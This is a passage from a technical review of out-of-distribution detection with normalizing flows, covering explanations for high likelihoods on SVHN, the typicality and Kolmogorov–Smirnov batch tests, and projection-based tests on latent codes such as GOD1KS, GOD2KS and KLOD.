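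Blocking the two shortcuts helped only partly. One remedy was a masking pattern that makes information pass through several layers before it returns to the part of the image it came from. Another was a narrow bottleneck inside the networks that compute scale and shift. With either remedy, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave clothes a higher average likelihood than digits, but a flow trained on CelebA still gave SVHN images a slightly higher average likelihood than faces.

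Flows have the capacity to tell the datasets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two cleanly. But it then gave CelebA's faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so training against one foreign dataset does little to help a flow detect others. Flows trained on features from a pretrained classifier instead of pixels do much better, which fits the view that pixel-level regularities cause the problem.

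Coupling layers cannot fully explain the problem, however. Osada and colleagues point out that PixelCNN has no coupling layers but has the same problem, and the same is true of the two flows from 2026 in the table. The more general part of the explanation still holds, since any good model of pixels has to exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

The abnormal likelihoods may not depend on image data either. In the master's thesis *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, De Bruin (2024) trained a bare coupling flow on Gaussian data and tested it on nearly 300 distributions. The abnormal likelihoods appeared again. As the test data moved further from the training data, their distinctive features had less effect on the flow's output, and they received likelihoods like those of the training data. Because the true density of the training data was known,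 these errors can be attributed to the flow.

### Simple images and low entropy

SVHN's images are smoother than CIFAR-10's, and smoothness alone might explain their high likelihoods. Osada and colleagues measured an image's complexity by the size of its JPEG2000 file. They made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, or more complex by adding noise, and passed them through five kinds of flow trained on CIFAR-10. The flows mapped simpler images closer to the densest region of the latent space. In the three flows with a variable volume term, that term was also higher for simpler images, so both parts of the likelihood increased with simplicity.

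They use this to explain why the codes of SVHN's house numbers have an ordinary length. Images unlike the training data should have longer codes, simple images have shorter ones, and for SVHN the two effects happen to cancel. The experiments support the effect of simplicity, but the cancellation is a conjecture.

A general identity shows how simplicity enters the likelihood. Let H(Q) be the entropy of a distribution Q, which is minus the average log-density of its own draws, and let D(Q‖M) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model M matches Q and grows as the fit gets worse. Then

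average log-likelihood of data from Q under M = −H(Q) − D(Q‖M)

Lower entropy thus raises the average log-likelihood of data, and a poorer fit to the model reduces it. Foreign data have a higher average log-likelihood than the training data whenever the gain from lower entropy exceeds the loss from poorer fit. This can happen even under a perfect model of the training data. Suppose each coordinate of the training data follows N(0, 1) and each coordinate of the foreign data follows N(0, 0.5²). The entropies are 1.419 and 0.726 nats per coordinate, and the poorer fit lowers the foreign data's average log-likelihood by 0.318 nats. Their average is therefore −1.044, compared with −1.419 for the training data. Over 3,072 independent coordinates, the difference of 0.375 nats grows to 1,152 nats.

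Like this example, SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values but different variances. Nalisnick and colleagues used an approximate calculation based on these facts to predict that their constant-volume Glow would assign higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, whatever its parameters. Osada and colleagues object that the calculation treats the latent and volume terms as the same across datasets, when in most flows they differ considerably.

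Serrà and colleagues proposed using an image's compressed size to correct for any distortion of the likelihood by complexity. For the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues, this correction raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.782. With CelebA as the training set, it lowered the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224 against CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 against SVHN. Kim and Yoon obtained 0.800 for CelebA against SVHN with a complexity correction on their residual flow, so results vary enough between the two implementations to make the correction hard to rely on.

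### Errors too small to notice

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think that the density models are wrong about the house numbers in SVHN. If these images never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, their true density is zero, and any model that gives them a positive density is wrong. Their arithmetic shows that the error can be small, so a model can be wrong about SVHN and still generate convincing images of animals and vehicles.

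If the training distribution consists of 1,000,000 equally likely images and the foreign one of 10,000 others, a perfect model gives each training image a probability of one in a million and each foreign image zero. Suppose 1% of the total probability moves from the training images to the foreign ones. Each training image drops to 0.99 in a million, while each foreign image rises to one in a million, because the 1% is divided among far fewer images. The average log-likelihood of the training data changes only from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% is enough to make them more likely than the training images, and the log-likelihood changes by 0.0001. Neither the usual measure of fit nor a look at generated samples would reveal such an error.

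The example works only if the foreign images occupy a much smaller region than the training images. This is plausible for SVHN, whose images are smoother, because there are many more ways to fill an image with texture than to fill it smoothly. Maximum-likelihood training also encourages such errors, because it penalises a model heavily for giving too little density to a training image but only lightly for spreading some density elsewhere.

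On this view, any success of the typicality test comes from correcting for a known error in the model. If the model assigns out-of-distribution images likelihoods that are too high, a detector can catch them by flagging unusually high likelihoods. The test's successes therefore don't show that the typical-set account is right.

The weak point is the assumption that the two distributions never overlap, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede is untestable. It seems fair for house numbers and animals, but less so for near-distribution data such as CIFAR-100. Model error is also compatible with the other explanations. For example, a bias towards predictable pixels would lead a flow to misplace density on smooth images. The explanations differ mainly in what they predict for a perfect model of CIFAR-10, which nobody has.

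### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model would not be enough to identify anomalous inputs. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes with the scale used to measure the data.

Suppose a factory makes square tiles whose sides are spread evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres. Every tile has the same probability density when measured by side length. When measured by area, the largest tiles have a third of the density of the smallest, because a small change in the side of a large tile changes its area more. When measured by how many tiles fit along a metre, the largest tiles have nine times the density of the smallest. A rule that flags low density would therefore flag the largest tiles if they were measured by area and the smallest if they were measured by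 the number per metre, even though the tiles are the same.

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to use it, a continuous invertible change of coordinates should not affect whether an input counts as an anomaly. Density violates this principle. The coordinate-by-coordinate transformation that Justel, Peña and Zamar used for their test makes the distribution uniform, so every input has the same density. Other transformations can produce almost any ranking of the inputs. To turn a density p(x) into a chosen positive score s(x), one can stretch the last coordinate at every point by the factor p(x)/s(x), which divides the density by that factor and gives s(x).

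Even if the codes must be Gaussian, the density of a given input's code can still vary between flows. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but exchanges the densities of two chosen points. In coordinates where the distribution is uniform, the map rotates a small disc so that the two points swap places, with the rotation fading to zero at the disc's edge. Two flows could therefore both fit the training data perfectly and produce perfectly Gaussian codes, while one places a given image near the origin and the other places it far out. This variation also affects typicality scores.

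Pixel values are one choice of coordinates among many, shaped by camera sensors, image processing and file formats. In one example, nearly all pixels are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but their colours all fall within a very small range. Their density is therefore as high as that of the dark pixels, so a rule that flags low density picks out only a particular shade of dark grey.

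The argument does not affect the ratio of two densities, which is the same in any coordinates because both densities are divided by the same stretch. A ratio needs a second distribution, which amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like. Bishop's rule can be read as such a ratio, with a background spread uniformly over pixel space. The probability of a region chosen in advance also does not depend on the coordinates. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath answer the argument by pointing out that a density of zero remains zero under any stretch. If foreign images never occur in the training distribution, no change of coordinates can give them a higher density than the training images. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes the densities positive everywhere.

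An invertible map cannot make two different distributions equal, so whether two distributions are the same does not depend on the coordinates. Tests on batches are therefore better justified than scores based on the density of one input, although the size of the difference they measure still varies with the coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh show that an input's density cannot guarantee anomaly detection. They do not explain why flows trained on ordinary pixels assign high likelihoods to images of house numbers in particular. A bias towards predictable, low-entropy images is a better supported explanation for that.

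### Adding noise to restore the order

If out-of-distribution images get high likelihoods because of their low entropy, adding noise should lower those likelihoods. Kim and Yoon first tested this using known labels, adding Gaussian noise only to the out-of-distribution images, from SVHN, and scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from almost 0 to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or two and a half grey levels.

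A working detector does not know which images to disturb. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), decides by resemblance to the training set:

1. Pass every training image through a ResNet-152, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and store its features.
2. For a test image, find the highest cosine similarity λ between its features and any stored ones.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), so that less familiar images receive more noise.
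4. Use the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

The flow needs no further training. The table compares SPEM with the plain likelihood and with λ used directly as the score, using the same residual flow or the same features for all three.

| Trained on, tested on | Likelihood | SPEM | Similarity λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
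| CelebA, SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM repairs the reversal, but the similarity alone, without any flow, matched or beat it on nine of the ten pairs that Kim and Yoon tried, and they do not claim that SPEM surpasses it. In a variant, they gave the flow only noise of the prescribed strength, without the test image. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.994, slightly better than with the image included. This is good evidence for the entropy account, because fainter noise is closer to a flat image and gets a higher likelihood. As a detector, though, the variant only converts λ into a likelihood.

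Kim and Yoon also tested whether the flow helps when the similarity is poor. They trained on SVHN and replaced λ with random values that separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM raised this to 0.816, but the plain likelihood scored 0.997 on the same pair, so adding the random values made detection much worse than using the flow alone.

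## Testing the likelihoods of a batch

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns overly high likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers, so a rule that flags low likelihoods misses them. With a batch of images, one can also check whether the likelihoods are distributed like those of the training data. To do this, one computes the log-likelihood of every image in the batch and the training set, then takes the two-sample KS distance D between the two sets of values.

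The test detects differences in either direction. D is at least 0.9 if ten images all have higher likelihoods than 90% of the training images, or if all ten have lower likelihoods than 90% of them. The 1% critical value for ten observations is 0.49, so the test flags both batches.

Flagging batches with a low average density would be simpler, but it makes the reversal worse. With the RealNVP that Jiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood of single images had an AUROC of 0.16 against SVHN, and the average over ten images had an AUROC of 0.01. With Glow, the ten-image average had an AUROC of 0.00. Averaging reduces chance variation, so when the two datasets are in the wrong order, larger batches are ranked wrongly more consistently. Flipping the sign would not solve this, because the order depends on the flow as well as the data. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the average density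 had an AUROC of 0.83 with RealNVP and 0.00 with Glow.

### The typicality test

The average becomes useful if the test flags it for being too far from normal in either direction. This is the typicality test of *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. For batches of M images, it works as follows:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), over the training images. The result, Ĥ, is an estimate of the model's entropy.
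2. From a held-out set of in-distribution images, draw K batches of M images with replacement. For each batch, compute the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and Ĥ.
3. Set the threshold at the value that 99% of these distances do not exceed.
4. For a new batch, compute the same distance,

ε̂ = |(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ|

and flag the batch if ε̂ is above the threshold.

Suppose Ĥ is 7,400 nats and the threshold for batches of two is 2,000. Two images with negative log-likelihoods of 5,000 and 5,200 nats average 5,100, which is 2,300 below Ĥ, so the test flags them even though their likelihoods are unusually high. It also flags two images at 9,600 and 9,800 nats, whose average is 2,300 above Ĥ.

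The first three steps take place before deployment, but the threshold is valid for only one batch size. Nalisnick and colleagues used K = 50 resampled batches and found that using more made little difference. With 50 distances, the 99% point falls between the two largest, so the threshold depends on only two of the resampled batches. A new in-distribution batch exceeds the largest distance about 2% of the time and the second largest about 4% of the time, so the false-alarm rate should be somewhat above the intended 1%.

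The typicality test compares only average log-likelihoods, so it can miss differences that the KS test detects by comparing whole distributions. Suppose the training log-likelihoods, after rescaling, follow a standard Gaussian, while half of the foreign ones lie close to −1 and half close to +1. Both averages are zero, so ε̂ shrinks towards zero as the batch grows and the typicality test cannot detect the difference. The KS distance between the distributions is about 0.34, and at the 5% level a batch of 16 gives the KS test at least an even chance of detecting it. The typicality test works better when the foreign log-likelihoods are simply shifted, because it can detect a small shift with fewer observations.

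### Results with Glow

Nalisnick and colleagues included the KS test on likelihoods as a baseline for their own method. They trained Glow on four datasets and ran every test at a 1% significance level. In each run, they used 5,000 test images to set thresholds and divided another 5,000 into batches as test cases. The table gives the fraction of out-of-distribution batches flagged, averaged over ten runs. NotMNIST consists of greyscale pictures of letters in many typefaces.

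| Trained on, tested on | Typicality, size 2 | KS, size 2 | Typicality, size 10 | KS, size 10 | Typicality, size 25 | KS, size 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST, NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN, ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
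| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, SVHN | 0.78 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

At a batch size of ten, both tests flagged every batch of house numbers (SVHN) under the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the case in which the plain likelihood does worse than guessing. The typicality test wrongly flagged at most 2% of in-distribution batches, and the KS test at most 3%, apart from an unexplained 8% for SVHN at batch size ten.

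The KS test did best on the hardest pair, ImageNet against CIFAR-10, where it flagged 89% of batches of 25 and the typicality test flagged 74%. The two sets of likelihoods evidently have close averages, and the KS test's higher rate suggests that they also differ in spread or shape.

With Glow, a two-sample t-test, the standard comparison of two averages, performed almost as well as the typicality test. On pairs of SVHN images under the CIFAR-10 flow, the t-test flagged 44% and the typicality test 42%. The resampled threshold helped more with PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, where the typicality test flagged 56% of pairs of MNIST digits and the t-test 23%.

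Another baseline measured how far the latent codes lay from the shell where Gaussian codes concentrate. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 35% of batches of 25 SVHN images. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the likelihood does better here because it also includes the volume term.

### The zeros at batch size two

The KS test flagged no batches of two in any of the 18 combinations of model and test data, including the in-distribution ones and those with PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. For the greyscale images, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the weak results at this batch size to overlap between the histograms of likelihoods. Overlap cannot explain why the KS test flagged no pairs of ImageNet images under the flow trained on SVHN, because the typicality test flagged all of them using the same likelihoods.

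A possible cause is the formula for the p-value. The usual formula relies on the distribution that √n·D approaches as n goes to infinity, a condition that *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) states explicitly. Two observations are very far from infinity. D cannot exceed 1, so with n = 2 and a very large training set, the smallest p-value that the formula can return is

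2e^(−2 × 2 × 1²) = 2e^(−4) ≈ 0.037

This minimum is above 0.01, so a test at the 1% level could never reject, however extreme the two images were. A common small-sample correction replaces √n with √n + 0.12 + 0.11/√n, but it lowers the minimum only to 0.011. With three observations, even the uncorrected formula can give a p-value as low as 0.005.

The exact calculation has no such minimum. The likelihoods of two in-distribution images both fall in the lowest fraction δ of the training likelihoods with probability δ², and both fall in the highest fraction δ with the same probability. The total, 2δ², equals 1% when δ is about 0.07. An exact test would therefore flag any pair in which both likelihoods are among the lowest 7% or both among the highest 7%. It would probably have flagged most of the ImageNet pairs under the SVHN flow.

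This calculation shows only that the formula could have produced the zeros. At the 5% level, a pair can be rejected under the formula. Nalisnick and colleagues report that changing the level from 5% to 1% made no notable difference to missed detections in preliminary experiments. If those experiments included the KS test on pairs, this result would count against the explanation. In any case, the zeros are weak evidence against using KS distances on very small batches. A detector that ranks batches by D needs no p-value, so the minimum does not matter.

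### Comparing with the training data or with the model

The typicality test requires an estimate of the model's entropy. Averaging the negative log-likelihoods of training images worked better than averaging those of samples generated from the model, although samples are the more natural choice because the entropy is the model's own. When samples replaced training images, the fraction of NotMNIST batches of 25 flagged by Glow trained on FashionMNIST fell from 1.00 to 0.00. For pairs of SVHN images under the ImageNet flow, the fraction fell from 0.78 to 0.29.

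Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* that a goodness-of-fit test checks whether data came from the model's distribution, whereas OOD detection checks whether they came from the distribution behind the training data. The two distributions differ because no model is perfect. OOD detection should therefore use the likelihoods of real in-distribution data as its reference, as the two-sample KS test on likelihoods already does.

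Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested several batch methods on probabilistic circuits, models that build a complicated distribution from sums and products of simple ones. They drew the reference samples from the trained model and set the target false-alarm rate at 5%. On five tabular datasets, the typicality test flagged 4.8% of real in-distribution batches when each batch had ten samples, but 75.3% when each had 1,000. Larger batches made the test sensitive to the small difference between the model and the real data.

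Held-out data avoid this problem. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) uses in-distribution validation data to estimate the entropy for a flow-matching model of EEG signals, which are electrical recordings of brain activity. It cites earlier experiments in which using validation data instead of training data made a negligible difference.

Shchur and colleagues also object to measuring the distance from the average symmetrically. Suppose in-distribution log-likelihoods extend 30 nats below their average but only 10 above it. A threshold of 30 avoids false alarms on the low side, but it misses an input 20 nats above the average, even though no in-distribution input is that high. They propose a two-sided p-value instead:

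p = 2 × min(share of in-distribution scores at or below the new one, share above it)

The input 20 nats above the average then has a p-value of zero. The choice matters most for single inputs and small batches, because averages over larger batches have a more symmetric distribution. The KS test needs no such correction, since it compares the batch with the training likelihoods whatever the shape of their distribution.

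### Different data with the same likelihoods

A test that uses only likelihoods cannot separate two datasets whose likelihoods have the same distribution. For example, reflecting the points of the two-dimensional Gaussian into two quadrants leaves the distribution of their likelihoods exactly the same, so neither the typicality test nor the KS test on likelihoods can detect the reflection, however many points there are. Counting points by quadrant would reveal it quickly, because ten points from the original Gaussian have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all landing in those two quadrants.

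A similar thing happened with real images. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained PixelCNN on FashionMNIST, the likelihoods of NotMNIST's letters almost exactly matched those of the clothes. At batch size 25, the typicality test flagged 1% of the letter batches and 5% of the clothes batches. The KS test flagged 1% and 4%, so comparing whole distributions did not help. The same overlap in likelihoods explains why the typicality test misses most CIFAR-100 batches under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

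The problem depends on the model as well as the data. With a variational autoencoder trained on the same clothes, the typicality test flagged 99% of letter batches of size two. With PixelCNN, the likelihood alone was not enough to separate letters from clothes, but a test called maximum mean discrepancy, applied to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to every pixel, flagged every batch of ten letter images. On MNIST's digits, that test flagged only 27% of batches of ten, while the typicality and KS tests flagged all of them.

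Zhang and colleagues doubled the contrast of SVHN's house numbers and found that, under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, their likelihoods then had about the same distribution as CIFAR-10's. Doubling the contrast doubles the differences between pixels, which adds about one bit per pixel value to the entropy if few pixels are clipped at black or white. SVHN's log-likelihood was originally 1.075 bits per pixel value higher than CIFAR-10's, so the change removes nearly all of the difference.

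The table gives the typicality test's AUROC for batches of ten before and after such changes. A factor below 1 lowers the contrast.

| Trained on, tested on | Contrast factor | Original images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 2.0 | 0.999 | 0.272 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.235 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 1.8 | 0.866 | 0.005 |
| FashionMNIST, NotMNIST | 0.005 | 0.871 | 0.238 |
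| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 10 | 0.997 | 0.958 |

Of the 14 datasets whose contrast Zhang and colleagues changed, only MNIST gave the typicality test an AUROC above 0.56. At a contrast factor of 0.005, NotMNIST's letters span little more than one grey level, so the test fails on images that look almost uniformly grey. An attacker who has a factor that works can change the contrast without the flow's parameters.

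Matching likelihoods should give an AUROC near 0.5, but many of these values are far lower. One reason is that a flow often fits its training images slightly better than new images from the same source. The average for in-distribution test batches is then slightly off Ĥ, and the average for a foreign batch can happen to be closer. For high-contrast SVHN, the AUROC fell from 0.335 with batches of five images to 0.272 with batches of ten. This fits the explanation, because larger batches make a fixed offset easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues warn that their CelebA results may be unfair to the typicality test because they could not get the training and test likelihoods to match.

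A foreign dataset can also score below 0.5 if its likelihoods have the same average as those of the in-distribution data but vary less. The KS test could still detect that difference in spread, but it could not detect a foreign dataset whose likelihoods had the same distribution as those of the in-distribution data.

Keeping more than one number per image can reduce the problem. Density of states estimation, one of the methods in the EEG study, uses the latent and volume terms separately as well as their sum, so it can separate datasets that have similar totals but different individual terms. Bhumika K and colleagues keep the likelihoods that a probabilistic circuit assigns to many parts of each input. On the tabular data, their test detected every foreign batch of 200, while the typicality test detected 65%. However, their test compares only the averages of these likelihoods, so it can still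 miss a difference between two distributions whose averages match.

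## Testing a batch by projecting its latent codes

Two batches with the same likelihoods can still have very different latent codes. The latent term of the likelihood depends only on a code's distance from the origin, not its direction, and the codes of out-of-distribution data may cluster in directions that are rare under the prior. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose two tests that use the codes themselves and don't compute a likelihood. GOD1KS compares a batch's codes with the prior, and GOD2KS compares them with the codes of the training images.

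### GOD1KS step by step

For a batch of b images and n directions, GOD1KS works as follows:

1. Run each image x_i through the flow to get its code, z_i = f(x_i). For a 32 × 32 colour image, the code has 3,072 coordinates.
2. Draw n random directions w_1, …, w_n. To draw one, take 3,072 independent standard Gaussian numbers and divide them by the length of the vector they form.
3. Project every code on every direction by taking the dot product w_j · z_i. Each direction now has b numbers, one for each image.
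4. For each direction, compute the KS distance D_j between its b numbers and N(0, 1).
5. Average the distances to get the batch's score, (D_1 + … + D_n)/n. A higher score means that the codes look less like the prior.

The comparison with N(0, 1) is valid for every direction w. If the coordinates of z are independent standard Gaussians, then w · z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … is also Gaussian, with variance w₁² + w₂² + …, which is 1 because w has length 1.

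Suppose a batch of five images has distances of 0.34, 0.25 and 0.46 along three directions. Its score is their mean, 0.35. This is typical, because five draws from N(0, 1) have an average distance of about 0.36.

Jiang and colleagues used the same directions for every batch, 50 with RealNVP and 100 or 200 with Glow. They found that averaging over directions gave slightly better and steadier results than using a single direction, and that with RealNVP the benefit levelled off at about 50 directions. The method needs no additional network and adds little computation beyond one pass through the flow.

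Averaging can also make the score more sensitive than any one of its KS distances. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, and the projections of a Gaussian code on perpendicular directions are independent. The 50 distances of an in-distribution batch are therefore nearly independent, and their average varies only about a seventh as much as a single distance. For batches of ten, a single distance is typically 0.26, give or take 0.08, while the average of 50 is 0.26, give or take 0.01. A foreign batch with an average of 0.30 would therefore stand out clearly, although a single distance of 0.30 would be within the normal range. Averaging helps in this way only if the foreign codes differ from the prior in many directions.

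With a very large number of directions, the GOD1KS score depends only on the lengths of the codes and the angles between them. Rotating the batch changes which direction gives which distance, but not the average distance. In-distribution codes have lengths close to 55.4 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If out-of-distribution codes have the same lengths but cluster on one side of the origin, their projections will tend to shift to the same side of zero. GOD1KS can detect this shift, but a test of code lengths cannot.

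Projecting onto either diagonal can reveal the reflected Gaussian, which no test on likelihoods can detect. The KS distance between the projection and N(0, 1) is exactly 1/8, so with about 118 points a 5% test has at least an even chance of detecting the reflection.

### GOD2KS and imperfect flows

GOD1KS assumes that in-distribution codes follow the prior, which is never exactly true of a trained flow. Suppose that in some direction the in-distribution codes follow N(0, 1.5²), while the foreign codes follow N(0, 1). The true KS distance from the prior is then 0.097 for the in-distribution codes and zero for the foreign ones. GOD1KS would rank the foreign batches as more normal, and more consistently so as the batches grew. Jiang and colleagues found this problem with Glow, where GOD1KS had an AUROC close to zero on several pairs of datasets.

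GOD2KS compares the batch with the training data instead of the prior. It runs the training images through the flow once and projects their codes on the same n directions. In step 4, it computes the two-sample KS distance between the batch's projections and the training projections in each direction. The other steps stay the same. In the example, the true distance becomes zero for in-distribution codes and 0.097 for foreign codes, so the foreign codes correctly have the larger distance.

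This version does not need the codes to be Gaussian, so it works with any prior and with a flow at any stage of training. It also works without a flow, by projecting pixel values directly. GOD1KS cannot do that, because pixels have no known distribution to use as the reference.

An invertible flow changes how a difference between two distributions spreads across directions, and therefore how easily a KS test on projections can detect it, although the flow neither creates nor removes the difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the regular shape of Gaussian codes helps. In their image experiments, testing the latent codes usually gave better results than testing the pixels.

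### Why one random direction can be enough

Two different distributions can have the same projection on some lines, but Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that they can't have the same projection on every line. A test that uses 50 directions needs a stronger result, which Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford (2007) proved in *A Sharp Form of the Cramér–Wold Theorem*.

Let X and Y be random vectors, and let m_k be the average of the k-th power of X's length. Suppose that every m_k is finite and that

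m₁^(−1) + m₂^(−1/2) + m₃^(−1/3) + … = ∞

By the theorem, if there is a nonzero probability that X and Y have the same projected distribution along a random direction, then X and Y have the same distribution. Two different distributions will therefore almost surely have different projections along a random direction.

The proof uses moments, which are averages of powers. The k-th moment of w · X is a polynomial in the coordinates of w. If two polynomials agree on a set of positive measure, they agree everywhere, so X and Y have all the same moments. The condition on the sum, known as Carleman's condition, ensures that only one distribution has those moments.

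Carleman's condition excludes distributions with very heavy tails. For a Gaussian, m_k^(1/k) grows roughly as √k, so the terms of the sum shrink only as 1/√k and the sum is infinite. For a log-normal variable (the exponential of a standard Gaussian), the k-th moment is e^(k²/2), so the terms are e^(−k/2). These add up to 1.54, so the condition fails. Only one of the two distributions has to satisfy the condition, and in GOD1KS the Gaussian prior does, whatever the foreign codes look like.

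The randomness of the direction matters because, for any finite set of directions fixed in advance, some different distributions have the same projections along all of them. Fixed directions can be enough if the kinds of distribution are restricted. *A Cramér-Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (2022) proves that projections onto any three distinct lines in the plane determine an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the Gaussians. Two lines are not always enough, since a standard Gaussian and a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8 have the same projections on both axes.

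Statisticians have built a family of tests on the 2007 theorem. According to *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (2025), such tests can be consistent and still require little computation. A consistent test detects any fixed difference with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, but consistency doesn't establish how large the sample must be. The theorem guarantees that two distributions differ along a random direction, but the difference may be far too small to detect in a batch of ten.

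### A Gaussian with correlation 0.8

Jiang and colleagues use this correlated Gaussian to illustrate their method. Suppose the prior is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and the foreign codes have a correlation of 0.8. Along a direction at angle θ to the first axis, the variance of the foreign codes is

1 + 0.8 sin 2θ

Along either axis, the codes have variance 1 and match the prior exactly. Along the diagonal from upper left to lower right, the two coordinates largely cancel and the variance falls to 0.2. Along the other diagonal, it rises to 1.8. The table gives the true KS distance from N(0, 1) and the number of codes at which the 5% critical value, 1.36/√n, equals that distance.

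| Angle to the first axis | Variance | KS distance | Codes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | no number is enough |
| −5° | 0.86 | 0.018 | 5,700 |
| −22.5° | 0.43 | 0.099 | 190 |
| −45° | 0.20 | 0.185 | 54 |
| 45° | 1.80 | 0.071 | 370 |

A random direction has no chance of falling exactly on an axis, as the theorem requires, but it has a one in nine chance of falling within 5° of one. A test along a direction that close to an axis would need thousands of codes. Even along the best direction, a test needs more than 50 codes for an even chance of detection, although a correlation of 0.8 is obvious in a scatter plot.

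Averaging over many directions makes the test less dependent on an unlucky choice of direction. However, the true distance averaged over all directions is about 0.07, well below the 0.185 of the best direction. Searching for the direction with the largest distance would not simply recover that advantage, because the search would also find directions in which in-distribution batches show large distances by chance.

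### Two Gaussians with opposite correlations

Jiang and colleagues ran their tests on the two Gaussians with correlations of +0.5 and −0.5. They trained a RealNVP on points from the first and used points from the second as out-of-distribution data. Scoring single points by their likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. The batch tests improved as the batches grew.

| Batch size | GOD1KS | GOD2KS |
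|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Even the exact density of the training distribution would give an AUROC of only 1 − √3/4, or 0.567. The RealNVP's likelihood did as well as this, so its low AUROC is not due to a poor fit. The similar results of GOD1KS and GOD2KS also suggest that the flow fitted the data well, since the two tests differ only in whether they compare the codes with the prior or with the training codes.

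The test needs large batches because the KS distances are small. The training points have a variance of 1.5 along one diagonal and 0.5 along the other. A simple perfect flow divides by √1.5 along the first and √0.5 along the second, which turns the training points into a standard Gaussian. The foreign points have the two variances swapped, so their codes have variances of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 and 1.5/0.5 = 3. The KS distance from N(0, 1) is 0.130 along each of these directions and smaller along all others. A single KS test along the best direction would therefore need about 110 codes to guarantee an even chance of detection.

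A test designed for this difference would need far fewer points. With batches of ten, counting the points whose coordinates have the same sign gives an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.67 for GOD1KS. But the count could not detect foreign Gaussian data that had the right mean and correlation and differed only in variance, whereas GOD1KS can.

### KLOD: fitting a Gaussian to the codes

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed KLOD, a different batch test on latent codes. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the batch's codes and the prior. A smooth invertible map does not change the KL divergence between two distributions, so if foreign images are far from the training images, their codes are equally far from the training codes. The training codes should be close to the prior, so Zhang and colleagues infer that the foreign codes are far from it,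 whether the likelihoods of the foreign images are higher, lower or the same.

This inference needs care because the KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. A distribution can have a large divergence from the training codes and a small one from the prior, even when the training codes and the prior are close. Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker form of the inequality for Gaussians, with a bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions. For other distributions, they assume the training codes match the prior closely enough that one can replace the other.

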